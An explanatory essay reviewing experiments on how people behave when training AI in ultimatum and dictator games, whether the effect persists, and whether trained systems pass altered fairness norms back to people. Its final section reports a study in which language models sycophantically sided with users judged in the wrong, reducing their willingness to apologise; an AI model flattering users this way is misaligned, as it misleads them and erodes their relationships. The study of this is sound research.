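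If people teach machines a stricter fairness than they practise, dictators who train an algorithm should be more generous than those who don't, even when they know which side they will be on. If fairness depends on the trainer's stake, training an algorithm should not change how much dictators with a fixed position give, but leaving their position to the coin toss should make them give more. The coin toss might also increase generosity equally with and without an algorithm, in which case the Frankfurt result would be about uncertainty in general and have little to do with training machines.

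The groups would need to be much larger than those in Frankfurt. If choices in the conflict games varied as much as they did there, the researchers would need about 230 dictators per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point difference.

The same people should also answer a set of ultimatum offers under the same conditions, so that the choice of game can't explain the result. They might refuse more low offers when an algorithm is learning, but give away no more of their own money. That would mean people are willing to teach a machine fairness by punishing someone else's greed, but not by giving up their own advantage.

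## The view that giving feedback changes the person who gives it

The woman who refused $3 because an AI was learning might accept it from a stranger once the training is over, or she might keep refusing. To test this, Treiman and colleagues (2024) invited participants back to play the same ultimatum game and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one in the first session kept up their stricter behaviour.

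According to Government Technology, participants came back two or three days after a first session that had taken only about five minutes. Kool described "really beautiful, clear patterns of persistence", and all three researchers considered this the most interesting result. If it holds, a developer can't learn former trainers' baseline behaviour by asking them the same questions without the AI, and needs to ask people who have never trained one.

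### Who comes back

Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable in a follow-up, which includes only the people who return. In the 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, many trainers expected to play the follow-up against the AI they had trained, for a larger bonus. Trainers who had tried to make that AI fairer by refusing low offers had more reason to return than trainers who had accepted every offer.

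Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 75 would normally accept $3 and 25 would refuse, and training has no lasting effect. In the control group, 80% of both kinds return, so 60 of 80 accept, or 75%. Among the trainers, 20 of the 25 refusers return but only 40 of the 75 accepters do, so 40 of 60 accept, or 67%. This difference in who returns would wrongly suggest that part of the training effect had lasted.

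Dropout would have to be extremely uneven to make a temporary effect look fully lasting. In the earlier hypothetical example, 40% of trainers accepted $3 during training. If the training had no lasting effect, only about 13 of the 75 accepters could have come back for the returning trainers to match that figure. Government Technology reports that participants played the same way as in their first session, so uneven dropout is more likely to have exaggerated the persistence than to have created all of it.

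Return rates could be similar even if different kinds of people left each group. A better check compares, separately for trainers and controls, the first-session choices of people who returned with those of people who didn't.

### Is it a habit?

Treiman and colleagues concluded that the new way of playing had become a habit. In psychology, a habit is a response that a familiar situation triggers, whether or not the person still wants its result. Someone who drives towards her old office after changing jobs is acting on habit. Researchers often test for habits by making a reward worthless and seeing whether people keep working for it, a method called devaluation.

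The follow-up resembles a devaluation test because a trainer who refused $3 in order to teach an AI no longer had that reason to refuse once the training stopped. Kool told WashU that the result was a "cool example" for researchers interested in habits because "the behavior continued even when it was not called for anymore."

But refusing an offer also denies the proposer his $7, and this was still true in the follow-up. The woman in the earlier example refused $3 only because she valued teaching the AI. With no AI to teach, she should take the money again. If she still refuses, habit is a reasonable explanation. But if training had instead raised her dislike of being behind, a, from 0.5 to 0.8, accepting would be worth 3 − 0.8 × 4, or −0.2, and she would refuse because she disliked the split. Another round of the same game can't distinguish habit from a change in her preferences.

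She also had very little practice, since each participant in the 2023 version of the game saw just 12 unfair offers. *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* covers five pilot experiments in which a total of 177 people received short or extended training on a smartphone task in everyday life. Its subtitle refers to "challenges in inducing devaluation with extended training", which suggests that habits are hard to demonstrate even in research designed to produce them.

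People may still have refused without much thought. Treiman and colleagues (2025) found that trainers seemed to rely more on intuition than deliberation. This makes it more plausible that people acted automatically in the follow-up, but they may have had the intuition long before the training.

### Other reasons to keep refusing

A former trainer might want to be consistent. If she turned down $3 on Monday, she might feel foolish taking it on Wednesday. Refusing all 12 unfair offers would also cost her only about 15 cents on average if the follow-up paid 15% of one round in 24, as the 2023 participants expected.

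A former trainer may instead have formed a lasting belief about what the task is for. The first session presented the game as a way to train an AI, and a later instruction to the contrary may not have changed her view. She may not have believed it, or she may have thought the researchers still wanted to see her defend fairness. Trainers who expected to meet their own AI may also have expected better offers. Expectations can affect the lowest offer people will accept, so a former trainer might refuse $3 because she expected $5.

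Her judgement of what is fair may also have changed. Refusing several low offers might have persuaded her that a $3 offer is less fair than she used to think, even between strangers with no machine involved.

These explanations make different predictions about tests that go beyond repeating the game.

| Explanation | In a new game | After a longer delay | In ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Little change without the familiar screen and choices | Could last, if she practised enough | No change needed |
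| Wish to be consistent | Little change, unless the choice seems like the same one | Fades as she forgets her answers | Her own ratings may shift to justify her refusals |
| Belief about the task | No change if the game seems unrelated | Lasts while she remembers the purpose | Changes for the training game, but not for ordinary splits |
| Changed fairness judgement | Stricter about other unequal splits | Should outlast her memory of the session | She rates low offers as less fair in ordinary games too |

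None of these explanations requires people's answers to change in the Krupka–Weber task, where they guess how others rate an action. A woman who has become stricter herself may still think most people would take the $3. Her guesses should change only if training altered her beliefs about other people.

All four explanations predict that former trainers will stay stricter when they play the same game two or three days later. It would be more informative to test them a month later with a different game, run by researchers with no visible link to the first study. If former trainers then refused more unfair offers or punished unfair dictators more often than controls did, it would be much more likely that their judgement had changed.

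### Learning someone else's standard

The participants in these experiments decided for themselves what to teach, but annotators, the people who label data or rate answers for AI developers, often have to apply someone else's standard. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation without an AI in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning of others’ preferences*.

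Each of the two experiments had 200 American participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants first played 25 rounds of the ultimatum game as responders, with offers of roughly 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the sum. In three rounds out of five, they also rated the offer's fairness from 1 to 7.

Next, participants answered offers on behalf of another responder, called the Teacher. Their decisions affected the Teacher's and the proposer's payoffs but not their own. After each decision, they learned what the Teacher would have preferred, and in some rounds they also saw the Teacher's fairness rating. The first experiment had 100 of these rounds. Participants then played for themselves, as they had at the beginning.

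The researchers set the offers and the Teacher's preferences in advance. For half the participants, the Teacher tended to refuse low offers but accept high ones, as most people do. For the other half, the Teacher tended to refuse high offers too, giving up a large share because the proposer would get too little.

Preferring to refuse $7 out of $10 is unusual. In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, accepting the offer is worth 7 − 4b, where b measures how much someone dislikes getting more than the other person. Someone who refuses must have a b above 1.75, but the theory assumes that b is below 1. If participants adopted this preference, they could hardly have been acting in their own financial interest.

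*Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports how each group changed between the beginning and the end of the first experiment. The table gives changes in rejections in percentage points and in fairness ratings on the seven-point scale.

| Offer | Rejections: Teacher refuses low offers | Rejections: Teacher refuses low and high offers | Fairness rating: Teacher refuses low offers | Fairness rating: Teacher refuses low and high offers |
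|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +18 | +14 | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| 30% | +14 | +12 | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| 50% | No reliable change | No reliable change | Slight rise | No reliable change |
| 70% | No reliable change | +9 | +0.32 | −0.54 |
| 90% | No reliable change | +12 | +0.28 | −0.76 |

People who had decided for the stricter Teacher became more likely to refuse offers that favoured them. Their rejection rate rose 10 points more than the other group's for offers of 70% (p = 0.013) and 15 points more for offers of 90% (p < 0.001). They also came to rate these offers as less fair. Their rejections of even splits did not change reliably, so they had not become more willing to refuse all offers.

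The woman's $3 corresponds to the 30% offer, where the evidence is weaker. Both Teachers tended to refuse such offers, and rejections rose in both groups, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise was due to the Teacher. Zhang and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people who learned from an indifferent Teacher changed little. In the new experiment, people refused more low offers without consistently rating them as less fair, probably because they already agreed with the Teacher that such offers were unfair.

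In the second experiment, participants got no feedback from the Teacher on the most extreme offers. They would know what to do with an offer of 90% if they had worked out the Teacher's underlying preference, but not if they had only memorized the Teacher's answer to each offer. Someone whose b is above 1.75 will also refuse $9 out of $10, because accepting is worth 9 − 8b, which is negative for any b above 1.125.

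Participants applied the lesson to the new offers. In the model that best fits their choices, a learner starts with a guess about b, which measures how strongly the Teacher dislikes inequality. When an answer doesn't fit, she moves her guess towards the nearest value that would explain it. For example, if her guess is 0.75 and the Teacher refuses $7, the nearest value that would explain the refusal is 1.75, and moving halfway there would bring her guess to 1.25.

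The preference also affected participants' own choices. From beginning to end, rejections of 90% offers rose by 12 points more among people with the stricter Teacher than among the others (p = 0.004). However, Zhang and colleagues show in the earlier version that only half of this gap came from people becoming stricter. Rejections rose by 6 points among people with the stricter Teacher (p = 0.060) and fell by 6 points among the others (p = 0.035). In the published paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a control group with no feedback or an indifferent Teacher would make the comparison clearer.

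In the first experiment, people who learned more from the stricter Teacher also changed their own later choices more. Each additional 10-point rise in their refusals of high offers on the Teacher's behalf went with an additional rise of nearly 3 points in their own refusals. This fits the idea that learning caused the change, though some people may be easier to influence in both settings.

An annotator who judges whether an AI has divided something fairly is in much the same position as these participants. She decides on someone else's behalf, loses nothing directly by her decisions, and learns from corrections which answers that person or company wants. She could start by applying a company's rule for dividing scarce goods at work and end up using part of it in her own life.

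It is unclear how likely that is. Participants in the experiments made their own choices soon after deciding for the Teacher, so the results don't show whether the effect would last even until the next day. They also thought they were learning what another person wanted, whereas annotators may see a company's guidelines as arbitrary rules that they follow only for pay. On the other hand, an annotator may apply the same guidelines for months.

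### When practice carries over

People can also learn behavior from incentives, without anyone correcting them. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In one condition, each game was likely to last many rounds, so players could earn more by cooperating if their partners cooperated in return. In the other, games usually ended quickly, and defecting earned more.

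Everyone then played one-shot games in which those incentives no longer applied. People who had practised under the conditions that supported cooperation shared more, trusted others more and were more willing to punish selfishness. The carry-over was strongest among people who relied on rules of thumb.

This makes it more plausible that brief practice in a laboratory can affect later choices. But the behaviour spread to games that people had not practised, and a general rule about how to treat strangers seems to explain this better than a habit tied to one familiar situation. Participants had learned from experience whether cooperation benefited them, while Treiman and colleagues' trainers had only the idea that an AI was learning from them.

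### Changed behaviour or a changed norm?

In the AI follow-up, people's behaviour stayed different for two or three days after the training. The follow-up did not separately measure what they thought was fair or what they believed others would approve of. The lasting difference could come from a changed judgement, a wish to be consistent, or a lingering idea of what the game was for.

Zhang and colleagues have direct evidence that participants' personal fairness judgements changed, at least for offers that favoured the responder. With the stricter Teacher, participants' ratings and choices moved in the same direction, although some may have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The ratings record participants' own views of each offer, so they can't show that a social norm changed.

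Peysakhovich and Rand's subtitle refers to "norms", but sharing and punishing are behaviours. The increase in trust suggests that people also came to expect better treatment from others. These expectations are only part of a social norm, which also includes people's beliefs about what others approve of.

None of these experiments shows that AI training changed a social norm. A few hundred people who train an AI separately online have little chance to change what a wider group expects and approves of. They may end up with stricter views about fairness, but those views would become a norm only if other people learned of them and started to share them.

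## Why people choose differently when an AI is learning

People may refuse more low offers while training an AI for different reasons than those that keep them strict a few days later. A woman who accepts $3 in the ordinary game but refuses it when an AI is learning may have thought it over and decided that machines should insist on fair splits. She may instead want more money and expect the AI to treat her better later if she refuses low offers now. She may not have considered the AI's future at all, and the low offer may just have annoyed her more than usual. She may also have felt watched, or guessed that the researchers hoped to see people stand up for fairness and acted accordingly.

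All four explanations predict that people in the 2023 experiments who expected to meet the AI would refuse more often. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need situations where the predictions differ.

### An AI that answers offers

The AI in the 2023 experiments was going to make offers, so a trainer could lose money by refusing a low offer and hope to earn it back later. Suppose refusing $3 led the AI to offer her $5 in the follow-up instead of $3. With one paid round in each session, she would lose 15 cents at the first session's 5% bonus rate and gain 30 cents at the follow-up's 15% rate.

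Treiman and colleagues (2025) reversed the AI's role in three experiments. Participants again decided whether to accept offers, but some learned that they were training an AI to respond to proposals in a follow-up session. Those proposals would come from either the same participants or other people in the study. A comparison group heard nothing about training.

Someone who cares only about money has no reason to refuse a low offer. Suppose she is offered $3 of $10 today and will later divide another $10 with an AI that copies her answer to $3 offers and accepts anything larger. If she accepts, she earns $3 now and can keep $7 later by offering the AI $3, for a total of $10. If she refuses, she earns nothing now and has to offer the AI $4 later, for a total of $6.

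If other people will face the AI, she has nothing to gain or lose later, but accepting still earns her $3 today. A trainer who wants money should therefore accept low offers in either case. If she will face the AI herself, she has an additional reason to accept them, so she should do so even more readily than someone in the comparison group.

The trainers rejected unfair offers instead. Together with the 2023 results, this is strong evidence that people weren't rejecting offers to earn more, because they refused low offers both when refusing might have earned them more later and when it could only lose them money. Treiman and colleagues (2023) point out that computer scientists who study how people manipulate learning systems usually assume that people do so rationally. If money was all these trainers wanted, their choices don't fit that assumption.

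The evidence would be stronger still if every trainer had understood what the AI would learn, but the 2023 instructions did not explain this. A trainer with only a vague idea might refuse low offers because she thinks this makes the AI "fair" and that a fair AI will somehow benefit her. She would be acting out of self-interest but be mistaken about how to serve it. With only a few cents at stake, as in 2023, she would have little reason to work out her mistake.

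Self-interest can still affect how people train machines. The dictators Klockmann and colleagues studied became more generous when a coin toss might give them a share of the other side's earnings.

### Does refusing mean not thinking?

Treiman and colleagues (2025) conclude that people rely more on intuition when they train AI. They treat rejecting an unfair offer in their game as an intuitive response driven by social norms, and accepting it as a deliberate one aimed at personal gain.

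That contrast leaves out people who deliberate and still choose fairness. A trainer could work out what refusing will cost her, today and in the follow-up, and still decide that an AI should not accept $3 out of $10. Her choice would be the same as that of someone who refused impulsively out of irritation.

An observer can learn little from a refusal about which of the four explanations is correct. Suppose the observer initially considers them equally likely. Suppose also that a money-seeking strategist who understands the 2025 game refuses $3 only 5% of the time, say by mistake, while a person of any other kind refuses it 60% of the time. After one refusal, the observer should put the chance that the person is a strategist at about 3%, and each other explanation at about 32%. More refusals would make the strategist explanation even less likely, but the other three would remain equally likely.

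People who think carefully about an AI responder can still reach different answers. One person may want the AI to refuse low offers so that greedy proposers learn to share. Another may reason that a machine has no use for money, so when it refuses $3, a human loses $7 and nobody benefits. The first position looks fairly ordinary in light of ratings collected by Niszczota and Antoniou, in which people judged a model's refusals on someone's behalf about as appropriate as a human's. A thoughtful trainer might well want to teach an AI to reject low offers.

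A $3 offer can annoy people in the comparison group too, so annoyance alone can't explain why trainers refuse more often. If the difference comes from intuition, training must affect how people decide, perhaps by making the annoyance stronger or by making them less likely to stop and think about the money.

In the invented example from earlier, 25% of people refuse $3 in the ordinary game and 60% refuse it while training an AI. Suppose people refuse 60% of the time when they answer on instinct and 10% of the time when they reflect. If q is the share who answer on instinct, the refusal rate is

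0.6q + 0.1(1 − q)

A q of 0.3 gives the ordinary rate of 25%. The rate among trainers could reach 60% if training made everyone answer on instinct, so that q rose to 1. But it could also reach 60% if q stayed at 0.3 and training changed what people decided on reflection, so that they then refused 60% of the time instead of 10%:

0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.6

Refusal rates can't show which of these happened, because they are identical.

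In this example, time pressure wouldn't help distinguish the two accounts, because if everyone had to answer on instinct, 60% of both groups would refuse under either one. Making people reflect would be more useful. If training works by making people answer on instinct, reflection should lower refusals to 10% in both groups and remove the gap between them. If training changes people's considered judgement, 60% of the trainers should still refuse after reflection, compared with 10% of the comparison group, so the gap would grow from 35 points to 50.

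Time pressure could still show whether training the AI changes people's instinctive reactions. If trainers refused more often than the comparison group even when both had to answer at once, it probably does.

One way to run both tests is to ask people for the first answer that comes to mind, under a tight deadline, and then let them think and answer again. This shows how each person's answer changes with reflection, although some may stick to their first answer just to look consistent. Simply allowing more time is not enough, since the 2023 participants had no time limit and nobody knows how they used the time.

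Researchers also disagree about how much thought goes into an ordinary rejection. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* describes a dispute over whether emotion alone is enough to make people refuse, or whether they must also consider the consequences, such as upholding fairness or protecting their reputation. The title supports the first view, but the word "can" leaves room for refusals that involve more thought. If both kinds occur in the ordinary game, a refusal during AI training is weak evidence of whether the person considered the consequences.

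Kool's comments on the earlier experiments lean towards intuition as the explanation. He suggested that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences, and told WashU that they "could just be taking the easy way out." This is only a guess, but it is plausible in a six-minute study with 24 similar offers, where refusing anything that looks unfair takes less effort than working out what an AI will learn.

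The intuition account fits especially well with the finding that trainers refused about as often whether they or strangers would meet the AI, and seemingly also when nobody in the study would. If people aren't thinking about the AI's future, who will meet it shouldn't affect their choices. But the same could be true of a reflective person with a firm principle, or of someone trying to please the researchers.

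### Being watched

Philip Payne, director of WashU's Institute for Informatics, called the effect of observation on research participants "an age-old problem in research" in a newspaper report reprinted by Government Technology. Responders in the ultimatum game tend to be stricter when they have an audience, as they do when they are training an AI.

The training effect persisted when the researchers removed the webcam picture, but trainers may still have felt watched because they knew an AI would learn from their answers. However, the study also paid people in the comparison group according to their choices, so they must have known that someone was recording those choices. Feeling watched can therefore explain the effect only if trainers felt more closely watched than the comparison group did.

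Knowing that an AI is learning from them may not make people more concerned with looking fair. Treiman and colleagues (2023) cite an experiment in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine than to a human. If people feel less judged by a machine, they should care less about looking fair when an AI is learning from them. But trainers who imagined the researchers studying the AI afterwards could have cared more.

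People's choices may depend more on what they think an AI is looking for than on whether it is observing them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people present themselves as more analytical, and less intuitive and emotional, when they think an AI rather than a human is assessing them. They do this because they believe an AI values analytical qualities more.

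Applied directly to the ultimatum game, this finding predicts the opposite of the training effect. A person who wants to look analytical should take the $3, since some money is better than none and refusing can look like a fit of temper. But a trainer, unlike a job applicant being assessed, doesn't need a good result from the AI. The finding does make it more plausible that people adjust their behaviour to fit what they think an AI wants, and a trainer who thought this AI was there to learn fairness might refuse the offer for that reason.

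The consent experiments in *Opting In?* (Treiman et al., 2026) test this more directly. People who opted in without reading the details knew that an AI would learn from them, but they behaved much like people who did not know of any training.

This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the idea that people choose differently because they are being watched. It isn't decisive, because people who skip the details may be the ones who don't care who is watching.

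### Doing what the researchers seem to want

Participants may also guess what a study is about and try to help, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. A participant training the AI in 2023 saw the words "Offer used to train AI" 24 times, beside offers that were often plainly unfair. She might easily have concluded that the researchers wanted to see whether she would teach the AI to be fair. Refusing an offer cost her only cents, so she had little financial reason not to help.

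Demand explains several results that are hard to reconcile with other explanations. A helpful participant doesn't care who will meet the AI, or whether the AI will make offers or respond to them. Removing a picture of a webcam doesn't change what the study seems to be about. In the consent experiments, the people who read about the training also learned the most about the study's purpose.

Demand may not explain everything. Each participant saw only one version of the instructions, so trainers couldn't compare them with the ordinary game to work out what difference the researchers expected. Someone told to train an AI to play a game for money could also just as easily assume that the researchers wanted it to play well, which would mean accepting every offer. And in the second consent experiment, a detailed notice changed behaviour about as much as a brief one, although it would seem to give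 participants more clues about what the researchers expected.

Researchers can measure demand effects by telling trainers outright what they expect. They could tell half of the trainers that they expect people to refuse more low offers when an AI is learning, and tell the other half that they expect fewer refusals. If these explicit statements changed the refusal rate by only 5 percentage points, the much subtler hints in the original instructions could hardly account for a 35-point gap. If the statements changed it by 30 points, demand could account for most of the gap.

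### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Four further changes would help distinguish the explanations. The table shows how each should affect the difference in how often trainers and a comparison group playing under the same conditions refuse low offers.

| Change | Considered judgement | Strategy for gain | Unreflective reaction | Observation or demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follow-up pays far more | Little change, or a rise if the lesson seems more important | Rises if the AI will make offers, falls if it will answer them | Little change | Little change |
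| The AI learns only from answers to offers of $4 or more | Disappears | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| A person learns instead of an AI | Shrinks if the judgement is only about machines | Remains | Remains | Remains or grows |
| No human sees individual answers | Remains | Remains | Remains | Shrinks |

Raising the stakes in the first session would make refusing more expensive for every trainer, whatever her motive. If refusing costs $3 in real money, a trainer who wants to please the researchers may stop, but so may one who sincerely wants to teach the AI a lesson. Raising the stakes only in the follow-up keeps the cost of refusing in the first session the same and changes how much a trainer who refuses strategically can gain later. It also gives her opposite incentives in the two roles, which makes the result hard to explain any other way.

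Telling trainers how the AI learns is probably the most useful change to the experiment. If the instructions say that the AI will not be trained on answers to offers of $1 to $3, refusing $3 won't affect what it learns. Trainers who were refusing for the AI's sake, or for their own later benefit, should then return to their baseline behaviour. Those who were reacting to an unfair split, or who think the researchers like to see low offers refused, have no reason to change.

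People seem to consider what they know about a machine's programming. Treiman and colleagues (2023) cite research in which participants offered more money to an AI programmed to maximize profits than to a bot that acted at random. But the test fails if trainers skim the instructions, the way most people in the consent experiments skipped the details. So they would have to answer questions about the rule correctly before starting, as the students in Frankfurt did.

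If the learner were a human instead of an AI, trainers would know that another participant would study their answers before playing the game. If they refused as many low offers as people training an AI, the effect would come from teaching or having an audience, rather than from anything specific to AI. A smaller effect would suggest that people hold machines to a stricter standard. A larger one would be harder to interpret, because people might care more about teaching a human or feel more embarrassed in front of one.

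Being observed is the hardest explanation to isolate, because an AI can't learn from answers that nobody records. But researchers can control whether a human reads those answers. An experiment could randomly assign people to four groups that differ in whether an AI is learning and whether a researcher reads each person's answers. In the two groups without a reader, software would pay the participants and, in the group with an AI, send it their answers. The research team would see only group averages for these two groups.

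The promise of privacy would have to be true and participants would have to believe it, which would probably be hard for people who take part in online studies for a living. If they did believe it, and training changed their choices by the same amount with and without a reader, observation by other people would be an unlikely cause. If people with a reader but no AI refused as many low offers as people with an AI but no reader, being watched could have as large an effect as training. Researchers would then need the fourth group, with neither a reader nor an AI, to tell whether either had any effect.

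## Whether trained systems pass altered norms back to people

When people refuse more low offers while training an AI, their refusals enter its training data, whatever their reasons. If the AI then treats $3 out of $10 as unacceptable, people who never trained it may come to agree, and refuse more low offers when they later supply training data themselves. This would create a feedback loop between people's choices and the AI's output.

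### Four links and some arithmetic

A trained system passes altered norms back to people only if four things happen. People give feedback that differs from the norm they usually follow, the system learns that difference, its output shows the difference to other people, and those people change their own norms in response.

A small model illustrates how the links combine (all its numbers are invented). Suppose a group's acceptance threshold is $3 out of $10. The group's feedback overstates this by 50 cents, so the system learns a threshold of $3.50. After seeing the system's output, people move 10% of the way towards it:

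new threshold = old threshold + 0.10 × (system's threshold − old threshold)

The first round adds 10% of 50 cents, raising the threshold to $3.05. If the next round of feedback again overstates the threshold by 50 cents, the system learns $3.55 and people's threshold rises by another 5 cents. After ten such rounds it reaches $3.50, and the formula sets no limit on how far it can rise.

In real life, people also learn what is fair from their families, their colleagues and strangers who have never used the system. Suppose that in each round these influences pull people back by 20% of the distance between their current threshold and the original $3. The second round then adds 5 cents and takes away 1, giving $3.09. The rise ends when the two forces are equal:

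0.20 × (threshold − 3) = 0.05, so the threshold settles at $3.25

It gets most of the way there within ten rounds, reaching about $3.22.

The result also depends on what people are trying to teach. If they always want machines to be 50 cents stricter than they are, the standard they teach rises along with their own. But if they have a fixed ideal of $3.50, the gap shrinks as their own standard approaches it, and their standard never goes past $3.50 even if nothing pulls it back. The experiments on AI training don't show which case is closer to the truth, because nobody has followed trainers over several rounds.

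If only one person in five reads the notice about training, as in the earlier example, and only those people overstate their threshold, the average overstatement is 10 cents. The threshold then rises by a cent a round, or settles at $3.05 if the same pull back applies.

Treiman and colleagues provide good evidence for the first link, at least in the ultimatum game. On the second link, the students in Frankfurt trained small programs that predicted most of their choices, which shows that a simple system can learn how one person divides money. It is much harder to tell what a large language model has learned from feedback, because its developers also train it on huge amounts of text.

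### How language models split money

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six language models play both roles in the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. Some prompts asked the model to play for itself and others to advise a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. They repeated each combination at least 50 times and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers. The table gives each model's averages over all these situations, alongside human averages from earlier research.

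| Player | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| People | 41.5% | 27.1% |

The models do not all follow the same norm. GPT-5 mini came close to the self-interest prediction in both roles, while two of the smaller models gave away more than half. Four of the six would accept less than the average person does.

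A model's average can also hide large differences between situations. In the regression estimates for $10, the larger Llama model offered about 92% when it played for itself against another AI, but about 20% when it advised a person who was playing against an AI. Someone asking for advice would encounter only the lower offer.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the very generous offers come from training on people's ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which might make a model too polite to bargain well. They did not test this idea, which would require comparing the same model before and after that training. Many of the models' written explanations described a generous offer as a way to avoid rejection, which is another possible reason. But Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations aren't reliable evidence of how a model arrived at its answer.

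The low thresholds are weak evidence against the loop. One would expect higher thresholds if stricter feedback had reached these models, but their developers may never have collected anything like a refused $3 offer. Models later than GPT-5 mini, the newest of the six, may also play differently.

Other language models have been far stricter as observers. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them with 1,159 Chinese adults in a third-party punishment game. One player divided 30 points that two players had earned together, keeping between 15 and 20. An observer with 10 points could then spend between 0 and 9 of them to reduce that player's earnings to zero. In the main comparison, each model played 1,017 times, each time with a description of one participant's age, gender and personality traits.

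All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If a person would punish a certain split 20% of the time, o3-mini would punish it about 75% of the time.

People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishing became more expensive, whereas the models' punishment rose sharply between an even split and one of 16 to 14, then stayed high. The models also responded less to the cost, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more when punishing cost more. The models had no real money to lose, but the human participants had very little at stake either, since a point was worth a hundredth of a yuan.

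Asking the players to rate their emotions also increased punishment, both in people and in the models, so how strictly a model punishes depends partly on how it is prompted. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. A simpler possibility is that the question made anger at unfairness more prominent in the prompt.

The two studies used different models, roles and prompts, so their results don't contradict each other. A user could still get a lenient answer from one model about an offer made to her and a harsh answer from another about an offer made to someone else. Neither study traces the behaviour to human feedback or tests whether feedback from people who knew they were training an AI made a model stricter. The second and third links therefore remain unproven for fairness in language models.

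### Learning an AI's mistakes

The clearest evidence for the fourth link comes from a task unrelated to fairness. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue samples. The diagnosis depended on whether a sample had more dark or more light cells. Some participants saw recommendations from a supposed AI, which classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly and misclassified the other ten, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

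In the second experiment, which had 199 participants, people with the AI misclassified 35% of those ten samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers switched the AI off, the people who had used it still misclassified 18% of such samples, compared with 5% in the other group. They also repeated the AI's mistake more often on five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, classifying an average of 2.9 in the AI's direction, compared with 2.2 for the others.

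A third experiment, with 197 people, found that practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors. Those who started alone misclassified 7% of the difficult samples, then 37% once they had the AI's help. Those who started with the AI misclassified 37% with it and 33% without it. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, which means many followed it anyway.

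These results show that people can learn a pattern from a machine and keep following it after the machine is gone, but only for some minutes. The results may not carry over well to fairness. The effect may be weaker there because most people have been dividing things with others since childhood, while participants had no firm opinions about an invented disease. It may also be stronger, because participants could check the AI's diagnosis by looking at the cells but would have no similar way to check whether $3 is a fair offer. The experiments also didn't compare the AI with a human adviser, whose mistakes people might have learned just as readily.

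Warning people about an AI's errors can weaken its influence on them. In the first of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students used a similar AI. Students who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of the difficult samples while the AI was on, compared with 20% for students who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for students who had read nothing about its accuracy. Once the AI was off, the rates were 7%, 13% and 19%, but these differences were no longer statistically reliable.

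In the second experiment, 100 people received a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and 98 did not. The warned group misclassified about 17% of the difficult samples with the AI and 14% without it, compared with roughly 30% and 28% for the unwarned group. The warning had no detectable effect on how people classified the new, evenly mixed samples. In the third experiment, people who had a warning and an AI still made more mistakes than people who had no AI at all.

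In the loop model, such a warning would lower the 10% by which people move towards the system. If it halved that figure, the threshold would settle at about $3.13 instead of $3.25. Nobody has tested whether people discount an AI's view of fairness after reading that its trainers may have been stricter than usual.

Vicente and Matute also cite work by Glickman and Sharot (2024) on human–AI loops in perceptual and social judgement. They conclude from it that people can learn from a machine without fully realizing it, and that using AI may reinforce existing biases. That research comes closer to a complete loop than an experiment with an invented AI does, but it doesn't examine how people split money.

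### Flattery and unfair treatment

People ask chatbots who was right in an argument. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of sycophancy, which it defines as a model affirming the user's actions and views too readily. The researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had voted that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases on average.

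The researchers then ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply from an AI that either supported them or agreed with the community. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Participants in both experiments then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing.

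| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 points | +1.03 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 points | −0.49 points |

The effects were clear in both experiments, but less than half as large when people discussed their own lives. The ratings record what people said they would do, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone apologized. Both groups talked to an AI, so part of the difference may come from the other AI making people more willing to apologize.

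Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that this could create a feedback loop, because developers who train a model on such ratings will make it more sycophantic. That is plausible, but they did not train a model on the ratings or test how such a model would affect new users.

This loop would push norms in the opposite direction to the one in the ultimatum game. People who train an AI by refusing a $3 offer teach it to be strict with a greedy proposer, whereas people who reward flattery teach it to be lenient with the people training it. A similar pattern may explain the conflicting results from St. Louis and Frankfurt, where trainers seemed to favour whoever was in their own position.

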